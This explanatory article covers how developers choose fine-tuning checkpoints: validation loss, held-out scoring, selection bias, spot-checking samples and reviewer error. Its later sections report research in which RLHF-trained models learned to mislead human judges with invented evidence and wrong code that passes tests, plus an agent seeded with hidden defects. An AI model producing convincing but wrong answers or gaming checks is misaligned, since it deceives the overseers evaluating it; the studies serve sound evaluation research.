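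Validation loss may be a better guide for other kinds of model. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) found evidence favouring loss for smaller classifiers, which assign inputs to categories rather than write text. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) examines whether validation loss reliably ranks language models across a broad set of fine-tuning runs.

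### Three claims about choosing a checkpoint

A selection rule that beats validation loss is of little use if the last checkpoint would have been just as good. For this reason, Chang and colleagues' study of checkpoint selection tested separately whether more validation data improves the choice, whether a rule beats choosing by validation loss, and whether it beats keeping the last checkpoint.

Their models had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The main analysis used 60 runs on maths problems, in 19 configurations. A configuration is a combination of model, dataset and training method, which the researchers repeated with several random seeds. They compared three rules:

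- *Generated accuracy* keeps the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly.
- *Checkpoint agreement* needs no answer key. For each question it finds the most common answer among the run's checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that most often gives the common answer. If seven of ten checkpoints answer 42, those seven get credit for that question, whether or not 42 is correct.
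- *Lowest loss* keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the same questions.

The researchers applied each rule with 32, 64, 128 or 256 validation examples, and with the full pool of 305 to 313. Because any one set of 32 might be unrepresentative, they averaged over 200 random orderings of the pool. They measured the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test questions, either the 500 in MATH-500 or 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

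They also trained 12 new models on commonsense questions to see whether the results would hold in another subject. For these runs, they fixed the analysis before training and chose the checkpoints before looking at any test result. The validation pool had 1,024 questions and the test had 4,000.

The table gives the average differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole configurations 20,000 times.

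| Task and rule | Full pool instead of 32 examples | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Maths, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Commonsense, generated accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
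| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

More validation data helped both rules that used generated answers. Both beat choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but neither clearly beat using the final checkpoint. The intervals for the gains over the final checkpoint include zero, but this does not prove that the choices are equally good, so Chang and colleagues call those gains unresolved. The intervals do suggest that any average gain in runs like these is small, at most about a third of a point.

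Results also varied between configurations. On maths, choosing by generated accuracy gave a better checkpoint than the final one in 9 of the 19 configurations and a worse one in 10. With only 32 validation examples, the chosen checkpoints scored an average of 0.31 points below the final one, although that interval also includes zero (−0.71 to 0.06). A developer with a few dozen validation questions may therefore do better to keep the last checkpoint than to choose the one with the highest score.

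Collecting more examples barely improved checkpoint selection by validation loss. On maths, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was 0.75 points worse than the final checkpoint with 32 examples and 0.70 points worse with the full pool. A small sample was enough to measure each checkpoint's loss, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss was often not the most accurate. Selecting by loss was still 0.57 points worse when the researchers kept only every fourth checkpoint and the last, so the result didn't depend on having many checkpoints to choose from.

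A further test on GSM8K used 1,024 distinct validation questions and 12 existing runs. Checkpoints selected by generated accuracy were 0.40 points better when selection used all the questions instead of 32 (interval 0.06 to 0.66). They scored 0.35 points higher than the final checkpoints, but with only four configurations the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34. They scored 0.45 points higher than the lowest-loss checkpoints, but that interval also included zero (−0.10 to 1.00).

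Choosing the checkpoint by loss hurt results much less in these experiments than in Kaur's run, where it lowered the win rate by more than 13 points. The two measures are not directly comparable, but training length probably matters as well. Most of Chang's runs made about three passes through the data, while Kaur's made 15 and improved greatly after the loss reached its minimum at epoch 2.

The learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights, may help explain why the last checkpoint is hard to beat. Kaur, Ye and Chang all reduced it as training went on, so the late checkpoints in a run tend to be similar. If someone interrupts a run while the learning rate is still high, the last checkpoint may be less dependable.

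### Why the best score is usually too high

The highest of several scores also tends to be one that luck has raised. Suppose a run leaves ten checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 60%. A test of 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so some checkpoints will score above 60% and others below it. If these errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would average about 64.4%, and a developer who reported it would overstate the checkpoint's accuracy by more than four points on average.

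This overstatement is called selection bias. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of questions. With 31 equally good checkpoints, the highest score would average about 66%. With ten checkpoints and 1,200 questions, it would average about 62%. Real checkpoints from the same run answer many questions identically, so their scores share much of the same chance error and the bias is smaller than in this example.

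Chang and colleagues measured the bias with a split-half test on 75 runs. For each run, they randomly split the test questions into two halves, picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They did this for 200 random splits per run, using each half in turn to pick the checkpoint.

The selected checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the half of the questions used to select it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Almost all of the apparent gain came from measuring the checkpoint on the same questions used to select it. Selection by checkpoint agreement, which doesn't use the correct answers, gave a gain of 0.28 points on the first half and −0.03 on the second. This method had a smaller bias but didn't lead to better checkpoints.

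An early checkpoint can be several points worse than a late one, and a modest test will detect that. But choosing the best checkpoint depends on the differences among the leading candidates, which are often too small for the test to measure.

A developer can avoid reporting a false gain by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and measuring it on another. Measuring the last checkpoint from training on the second set too shows whether the selection helped. Using the same questions for selection and reporting also inflates public leaderboard scores when a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best.

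### Choosing from the training log

Scoring every checkpoint on held-out prompts takes time, and some developers have no suitable prompts to spare. In reinforcement learning, training already records the model's answers and their rewards. Nguyen and colleagues proposed using these records to choose a checkpoint without generating new answers.

Their method, uncertainty-guided checkpoint selection, takes the questions from the training steps just before each checkpoint and ranks them by how uncertain the model was, measured as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its answers. It then averages the reward on the most uncertain questions and keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. The researchers reasoned that progress on hard questions is a better sign of general ability than an average dominated by easy ones.

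In the main experiments, each step used 8 questions with 8 answers per question, and the method drew on the previous 100 steps, or 800 questions. If the method keeps the hardest 3%, it computes the score from 24 questions and 192 answers.

The researchers compared the method's choice with the last checkpoint for three small models trained on GSM8K, using four maths tests. The method's choice scored higher in 8 of the 12 comparisons, and the last checkpoint in the other 4. The clearest gain was for Falcon3-1B on MATH-500, where the method's choice scored 20.2% and the last checkpoint 17.5%. Many of the other differences were small relative to the variation between the three runs in each setting. One test had only 50 problems, so each problem was worth 2 percentage points.

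The method takes almost no extra work once the logs exist, but there is still little evidence that it works better than choosing the last checkpoint. It also depends on the reward used in training. If that reward overrates some answers, as happens in overoptimisation, the method can favour a checkpoint that has learned to produce them.

### When reinforcement learning comes next

The checkpoint that scores best after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that high SFT scores can mislead developers about the results of reinforcement learning.

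One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model already writes at least occasionally. In an extreme example, checkpoint X always solves 60% of the training problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint Y has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. X scores higher on a single attempt, 60% to 50%. If each checkpoint tries every problem eight times, X still solves only 60%, but Y solves about 99.6% at least once.

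Training on those attempts would teach X very little. Its eight answers to a problem are either all correct or all wrong, so comparing them doesn't show which to make more probable. Y produces both correct and incorrect answers to nearly every problem. A developer who plans further training therefore needs to know how often each checkpoint succeeds over several attempts, as well as its single-attempt score.

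### Tasks without an answer key

Much of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Chang's models answered maths and commonsense questions, Ye's gave short factual answers, and Nguyen's solved maths problems. Kaur's run, *LIMA* and InstructGPT involved open-ended requests. Both kinds of task therefore support the finding that validation loss reaches its minimum too early. The finding that choosing a checkpoint by held-out score is barely better than taking the final one rests almost entirely on tasks with checkable answers, and on models of at most 14 billion parameters trained on small datasets.

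The maths result may not carry over to letters, summaries or advice. Further training can make these answers longer, more formulaic or more flattering without changing whether their facts are correct, so the last checkpoint could be worse in ways that an accuracy test would miss. A held-out win rate might detect the change, and choosing a checkpoint by it could then help more than selection did on maths. But win rates depend on the judge's preferences. If a model judge scores long answers higher, adding prompts will make the win rate more precise but won't remove that bias.

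Checkpoint agreement is also unsuitable for most open-ended writing. Ten checkpoints that agree on a numerical answer will rarely write the same condolence letter, so there is no common answer to match. A developer could group the letters by content or tone, but would then need a judge to do the grouping.

Selection bias can arise in any kind of task when someone picks the best of several candidates using a noisy comparison, and reading sample outputs is one such comparison. Someone who reads five answers from each of ten checkpoints and keeps the favourite has picked the highest of ten uncertain scores, each based on far fewer prompts than the 100 that Kaur and colleagues used.

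## How is a spot check done, and what has it caught?

Reading a handful of answers is a good way to find faults that no score measures. By doing this, developers at the AI company Hugging Face found that a bug had removed every system message from the training data of a model whose benchmark scores looked fine. However, reading so few answers is a poor way to rank ten similar checkpoints.

Many people informally test models this way. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) examines 40 public reports from blogs, forums and social media in which people judged models' answers to particular inputs. A developer who has to choose a checkpoint needs more precautions than a blogger does. The precautions below are mostly ordinary experimental practice, and each prevents a particular mistake.

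### Choosing the prompts

The reader writes the prompts before seeing any output from the new checkpoint, and gives every checkpoint the same ones. Someone who makes up questions along the way tends to pursue whatever looks interesting, and may spend ten minutes on one odd reply about refunds without asking about deliveries. If each checkpoint gets different questions, one may look better only because its questions were easier. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe a careful version of this in *Agaram 2.5B*. They built a chat model for Tamil and English, chose a checkpoint for public testing, then wrote 50 everyday prompts and fixed the list before generating any replies.

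A useful set of prompts mixes ordinary requests, hard ones and some unlike the training data. For a customer-service assistant, these might be "Where is my parcel?", a refund request for a discounted gift bought abroad, and a message from someone who has contacted the wrong company.

Ordinary prompts are worth including because they make up much of what users send. When Kumaresan and colleagues opened their model to the public for four days, about half of the messages in the first two days were greetings, small talk or questions about who it was. The model answered "hi" with a looping list of its own topics. Hard prompts are useful because two checkpoints may handle every easy request equally well. Unfamiliar prompts can reveal that a behaviour depends on an accidental feature of the training data. In the Agaram data, for example, every conversation that included a search result included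 a relevant one. When a real Wikipedia search returned an off-topic article, the model paraphrased it as its answer.

A fixed set of test prompts becomes less informative once developers start training on its failures. An early Agaram checkpoint gave no helpline number in its replies to ten test messages from users in distress. After further training on similar scenarios, the model gave the number in seven of the ten. Some of the training scenarios matched the test messages, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the model would reply to a new message. Kumaresan and colleagues therefore recorded whether each prompt set had influenced the training data, the choice of checkpoint or neither. Developers can also reserve some prompts for the final candidates.

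### Generating the answers

Some faults appear only after the first reply, so the check should include conversations of several turns. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can either reason at length or answer directly. An early version could not reliably switch on its reasoning mode after the first turn, and the developers had to add multi-turn examples to the training data.

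*AdaTutor* (2026) describes choosing a maths tutor's checkpoint by running complete five-turn tutoring conversations. The checkpoint with the best final accuracy, from step 220, reached 91.92%, compared with 88.55% for the one with the lowest validation loss, from step 120. Selection bias may explain part of that gap, and the comparison doesn't show which checkpoint a single-turn test would have chosen.

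A reader comparing two checkpoints over several turns should also prepare the follow-up messages, such as "That isn't what I asked," which fits almost any reply. Free conversation tests a wider range of behavior, but the two conversations soon diverge, so it is better for exploring one checkpoint than for comparing two.

Each prompt needs several samples. If a fault appears in one answer in five, a reader who takes a single sample will miss it 80% of the time. The settings, including the temperature, system message, tools and length limit, should match those users will get. If a company serves its assistant at a temperature of 0.7 but tests it with greedy decoding, the reader sees one fixed answer to each prompt, while customers will get many different ones. The reader should also keep every sample, because rerunning a prompt until the answer looks typical hides the variation that the samples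 are meant to show.

### Reading the answers

The previous checkpoint's answers should appear beside the new ones. Without them, a reader may blame the latest training for a fault the previous checkpoint already had. A colleague or a program should hide the labels and shuffle the order for every prompt, because readers tend to find the improvement they expect. This is only a partial safeguard, because if the new checkpoint opens every reply with thanks, the reader will recognise it after a few pairs.

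Readers should write down what is wrong with an answer as well as which answer they prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But the models were copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts and 98% for articles. The labelling instructions said nothing against copying, and labellers had no way to mention it when voting for the better summary.

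Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 11 and 20 for a model that paraphrased more. Whether copying is a fault therefore depends on what the developer wants, but the developer has to know about it to decide. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems or propose a correction, partly because two readers may agree that a problem is real even if they disagree about which problem matters most.

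The reader should finish these notes before looking at any score, because someone who knows that the new checkpoint's reward has risen may see a long answer as thorough when they would otherwise have called it padded. Copying out the words that caused the objection also helps. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, remarks that it can be very hard to identify what is off about a strange model, as it was for the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. A colleague can check "praises the customer's question in four of five samples" against the same answers much more easily than "the tone is wrong".

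### Choosing which logged answers to read

Training and evaluation can produce thousands of scored answers, far more than anyone will read. Targeted reading means choosing to read the answers most likely to contain a fault.

The highest-reward answers are a good place to look for overoptimisation, because answers that the reward model overrates collect there. Reward scores are comparable only within a prompt, so the reader should take the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt, not the highest scores in the whole log. Kumaresan and colleagues found an overrated example while reviewing question-and-answer data for an earlier model. Faulty text scanning had reduced one source passage to little more than a single repeated letter, but a model judge scored the example 0.97 because the answer correctly copied the only readable string in the passage.

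A reader can also find the prompts where the average reward rose most between two checkpoints, and compare both checkpoints' answers to see what raised it. If the customer-service assistant's biggest gains all come from answers with a new paragraph of thanks, that paragraph is a likely cause. Each prompt's average should cover several answers from each checkpoint, or many of the largest rises will be due to luck in sampling.

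The longest answers are also worth reading, because many reward models give longer answers higher scores. These answers may contain padding, repetition or text that breaks off at the length limit. Sorting by length doesn't require a reward model, so it works for supervised fine-tuning too.

All three methods find faults, but none shows how common a fault is. Suppose 40 of 2,000 logged answers (2%) contain an invented refund rule, and the reward model rewards that rule so strongly that 20 of these answers are among the 50 with the highest scores. Someone who reads those 50 will find the fault in 40% of them, 20 times the true rate.

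Only a random sample can estimate how often a fault occurs. In this example, a random sample of 50 answers would contain one faulty answer on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none, so random reading is a poor way to discover a rare fault. A program should draw the sample, and the reader should assess every answer in it, including the dull ones. The estimate applies only to the collection sampled. A sample of answers to test prompts doesn't show how often customers will meet the fault, because customers may ask different things.

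A list of known faults can give the wrong idea of which ones matter most. Before the Agaram project's public test, the developers inspected replies and found four types of failure: the model was confused about its own identity, handled harmful requests and users in crisis badly, repeated irrelevant search results, and got facts wrong. They ran three rounds of training on these failures. In the stored conversations from the first two days of the test, about two thirds of the model's 491 replies still failed, including 205 that were incoherent or off-topic and 45 that got facts wrong. Inspection had not shown that incoherent small talk would be so common. The conversations came only from visitors who agreed to have them stored, so these figures may not represent all users.

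### The missing system messages in SmolLM3

A system message is text placed before a conversation to tell the model how to behave, for example by giving it a character. While developing SmolLM3, Hugging Face fine-tuned an early version on 96,555 examples. About 64% came from SystemChats, a collection in which a system message sets the assistant's character. The benchmark scores looked fine, but when the developers used a system message to tell the model to act as a pirate or another character, it consistently ignored the message.

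The problem came from a bug in the code that prepared the training data. SmolLM3 used a chat template, a set of rules for arranging each conversation as text, with a field for custom instructions. The bug left this field empty in every training example, so the template filled it with its default message, which described a helpful assistant named SmolLM.

In one example, a user asks for help with an iPhone and the assistant replies as a vampire. The original instruction told it to be a "vampire technologist", but the model was trained on the reply with a default system message in place of that instruction. Other examples put the same default message before different characters. The message therefore didn't indicate which character would follow, so these examples could not teach the model to use it. Hugging Face reports that the model also tended to switch characters at random mid-conversation.

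The scores couldn't reveal this because the benchmarks tested other abilities. Hugging Face's chosen set covered competition maths, programming, graduate-level science, instruction following, general chat, tool use, several languages, altered maths problems and long documents. None of these tests is designed to check whether the model keeps to a character given in the system message. The closest is IFEval, which checks requirements such as a word limit, but it puts them in the user's message, so a model can meet them all and still ignore the system message. The bug probably wouldn't have shown up in validation loss either if the held-out examples had gone through the same code.

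Fixing the bug left the scores unchanged, for the same reason, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that the fix did nothing. Hugging Face had also started training before many of its planned tests were ready, but finishing them sooner would not have helped because none of them measured this behaviour.

This case is stronger evidence than most stories about reading samples because it doesn't depend on taste. The odd behaviour came from a specific error in the code, which anyone could verify. The case is weaker evidence of how often reading samples turns up such errors. The playbook advises developers always to "vibe-test" their models and claims that this will reveal subtle data bugs "more often than not", but it doesn't report how many checks found nothing.

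A spot check of the first SmolLM model had found a gap in its training data rather than a coding error. Hugging Face had fine-tuned the model on WebInstruct, a dataset that seemed excellent but was heavily scientific. When someone asked the model "How are you?", it answered with equations. The data lacked ordinary conversation, so the developers created a dataset of everyday chats, which they describe as crucial for teaching small models basic conversation.

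### The reversed reward

In an older case, Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive, happy tone. A change to their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people would rate worst, and nobody with the power to stop the run was reading its output.

Reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was to keep the model close to natural language. Training in effect maximised

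−r − β × KL(trained ‖ start)

where it should have maximised r − β × KL. The model wrote fluent English while looking for the lowest rating it could get. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only after the run had finished. Reading one sample would have exposed it. A graph of the quantity that training was maximising could have risen as it does in a healthy run, and the KL penalty would have kept the divergence from looking alarming.

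Ziegler and colleagues proposed giving every labeller a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt a production line. This implies that labellers saw the explicit text during the run but had no quick way to act on it. Automatic samples at every checkpoint are useful only if somebody reads them and can pause the run.

### What recent technical reports disclose

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 often mention hands-on testing of checkpoints but cover it much more briefly than benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the open model's developers trained versions with different learning rates and used benchmark scores to pick the best candidates. They then asked each candidate a series of "vibe-test" questions to help make the final choice. The final supervised model was a weighted average of two checkpoints. The developers used the same questions again after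 preference training. The account of the selection omits the questions, the answers, and whether reading the answers changed any decision. Because the scores came first, nobody would have read answers from a checkpoint that wrote well but narrowly missed the shortlist.

The report on *Paritok-4B* (2026), a model that shortens the files and messages a coding agent has to read, compares the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out passages. Step 2,200 scored marginally best, but the developers released step 2,000, the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. They acknowledge that anyone who repeats the published comparison would choose step 2,200.

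The developers don't describe the four tests, so an outsider can't judge how much passing all of them should count. They also objected that the final checkpoint, from step 2,538, shortened top-priority passages more than second-priority ones on one test workload, contrary to the design. But their audit had found the same reversal in the training data, where the typical top-priority passage kept 38% of its length and the typical second-priority passage kept 41%, so the checkpoint may simply have learned it from there.

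After three epochs of initial training, Kumaresan and colleagues couldn't use validation loss to choose among the three checkpoints. A model judge rated 52 of 100 replies from the first epoch's checkpoint usable, and 45 of 100 from the third's. Kumaresan, a native Tamil speaker, then compared those two checkpoints on 30 prompts without knowing which was which, and preferred the third epoch's reply 17 times and the first's 8 times. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison did not show that the judge was wrong. The team continued from the third epoch.

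That comparison was the project's only human rating of model replies. An AI assistant did much of the later side-by-side reading, and nobody rated the released model's replies at scale. For a final test, the team kept 100 human-written prompts away from every model until it had chosen the checkpoint, then had a model judge compare the answers.

The *Multilingual-Dolci-SFTed Olmo3 Checkpoint Viewer* publishes successive checkpoints' answers to the same prompts in seven European languages, alongside the starting model's answers, so outsiders can do their own spot checks. Readers can see which checkpoint gave each answer, but they need to match checkpoints carefully when comparing runs. Two of the runs processed the same number of examples but took 3,998 and 5,398 steps, because translated text fills more tokens. According to the viewer's notes, both runs are fully trained only at the last position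 on its slider.

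## When does reading samples mislead?

Reading samples misleads people when they read too few answers or misjudge the ones they read. Reading more answers helps only with the first problem. Someone who can't tell an invented citation from a real one will accept invented citations in 500 answers as readily as in 50.

### How many answers it takes to see a rare fault

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of a checkpoint's answers, and someone reads n answers drawn at random. The chance that none of them contains the fault is

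P(no faulty answer) = (1 − p)^n

If 2% of a model's answers have a fault, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing no faulty answers. The table gives this chance for other fault rates, and the number of answers someone must read to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

| True fault rate | Chance that 50 answers show no fault | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
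|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same numbers as the last column, so a 1% fault takes about 300 answers. The shortcut also works in reverse: if someone reads 30 answers and finds nothing wrong, 3/30 gives an upper limit of about 10% on the fault rate. At that rate, 30 clean answers would still turn up about 5% of the time. The true rate may well be much lower, but 30 answers are too few to show it. With 300 clean answers, the limit falls to about 1%.

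Someone who reads a small sample can miss faults that are rare but matter in practice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites figures for clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% of cases had hallucinations and 3.45% had omissions. If each case is one summary, someone who read 50 at random would have a 48% chance of seeing no hallucinations. At the same rate, a hospital that produced 10,000 summaries a month would file about 147 with hallucinations.

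Detecting a change between checkpoints takes even more reading. Suppose the fault rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and someone reads 50 answers from each checkpoint. On average, they will find one faulty answer from the old checkpoint and two from the new one. But they will find more faulty answers from the new one in only about 61% of such comparisons. In the rest, the two will tie or the new one will look better.

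### Many answers to one prompt

The formula holds only if each answer is independent evidence, and answers to the same prompt usually are not. Suppose a customer-service assistant invents a refund rule whenever a customer mentions a gift card, and 2% of customers do. Someone who reads one answer to each of 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 13% chance of missing the fault. If they instead read ten answers to each of ten prompts, that chance rises to 82%, because the extra answers to a prompt show the fault only if the first one does.

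Most faults depend partly on the prompt and partly on chance. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 answers, ten to each of ten prompts, give about as much information as 18 answers to separate prompts.

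Reading several answers to one prompt shows little about how the model handles other prompts. To estimate how common a fault is, a reader with time for 100 answers should read one answer to each of 100 prompts. The prompts also need to differ in more than wording, because 100 versions of "Where is my parcel?" may test little more than one version does.

### Hand-picked examples

A person who chooses which answers to show can make a poor checkpoint look good or a good one look poor. If a checkpoint writes an acceptable apology letter only one time in ten, someone who generates 20 letters has an 88% chance of getting at least one acceptable letter to show. If another checkpoint fails only one time in 20, a critic who generates 20 letters has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure to post online. Anyone who saw only those two letters would prefer the first checkpoint, even though it fails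 far more often.

An answer that someone hand-picked shows that the checkpoint can write such an answer. To judge how often it does, the reader needs to know how many answers that person generated and how they chose this one. People also pick examples without meaning to, for instance when they remember the funniest reply from an afternoon of testing and forget the 40 ordinary ones.

Research papers print hand-picked examples too. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) shows two answers to a technical question about how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. A smaller model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers uses the same layout of overview, list and closing summary, but its answer is completely wrong. This example shows that good formatting can hide an error but not how often that happens,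 so the paper's argument depends on its wider tests.

### When the style improves and the knowledge doesn't

Gudibande and colleagues studied model imitation, in which developers fine-tune a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had shared publicly. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

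Tests with known answers gave a different result. On Natural Questions, which consists of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10. Benchmarks of general knowledge and programming also showed no improvement, and more imitation data didn't help.

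The training had changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 classified 57% of the original model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% after training on the largest dataset. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81% of the time. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in confident, well-organised answers. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, so replacing the crowdworkers with a model judge would not have exposed the problem.

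The crowdworkers did see a real improvement, however, because the imitation models stayed on task, while the original models often failed to follow instructions. The study compares ratings on one set of prompts with accuracy on another, so it doesn't measure how many errors the crowdworkers overlooked. But it does show that a developer who read samples before and after this training could be right that the answers had improved and still not notice that the model had become less accurate on factual questions.

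### Confident answers hide errors

To test the effect of tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

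The crowdworkers wrongly marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. These comparisons leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

Careless reading is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt as an attention check, and crowdworkers rated these below the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be true. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences how they judge each quality. If so, giving readers a checklist will only partly solve the problem.

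Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). The correlation alone doesn't establish whether a confident tone raised the ratings or better answers sounded more confident. The researchers also acknowledge that their error labels are not strictly unbiased.

A reader who misses the same share of errors in every answer can still rank two checkpoints correctly, given enough answers. The ranking goes wrong when training changes the model's tone. If the new checkpoint makes as many errors as the old one but states them more confidently, the reader will notice fewer of them and conclude that the model has become more accurate.

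### Training that makes errors harder to see

Training on human preferences can also change which errors remain. People penalise the errors they notice, so training tends to remove those and leave the others. Suppose a checkpoint makes 100 errors on a test and readers notice 50 of them. If further training removes 45 of those and none of the rest, readers will find 90% fewer errors, although the true number has fallen by only 45%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do research. If people's feedback is wrong in a consistent way, training on it produces systematic errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch.

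In that example, the checkpoint still improved. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a worse outcome in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where reinforcement learning made wrong answers more convincing but barely increased the number of correct ones. Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. For the questions, 35 experienced readers saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct. For the programs, ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, paid more for correct judgements, and did not reveal whether an answer came from before or after reinforcement learning.

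The experiments used two reward models for the questions, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
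| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first row, readers rejected 59 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 35 after it. A developer who counted only the errors readers found would think training had removed two fifths of them, even though the model still got every one of these questions wrong. With that reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than guessing at random.

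The readers tried just as hard when judging the trained model. Those answering questions used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the programmers wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Wen and colleagues warn that developers, who are also human readers, might miss this kind of failure in spot checks.

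Other researchers later re-ran the published code and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. It could do little except guess and argue persuasively. The reward models received the question, the options and the model's argument but not the passage, so they could not check its claims. In the re-runs, the trained model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

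The critics repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a language model that could handle longer text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore had a large effect but doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies. The critics had limited computing time, tested only this one of the three settings, and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result.

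The original researchers replied that common training software also shortens long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They said they had deliberately withheld the passages from the specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics objected that the paper hadn't mentioned shortening the texts or withholding the passages.

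This criticism doesn't undermine the measurements of the readers. People accepted wrong answers far more often from one version of a model than from the other, whatever caused the model to write them. Even before reinforcement learning, they accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. The evidence for the claim that ordinary training produces this effect is much weaker. The question-answering results show what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the source, but they provide little evidence about training where both do. The criticism applies less to the programming result, but that result comes from ten students and one 7-billion-parameter model.

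### Expert readers miss errors too

Recent studies suggest that skill helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the researchers had the agent write code with a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

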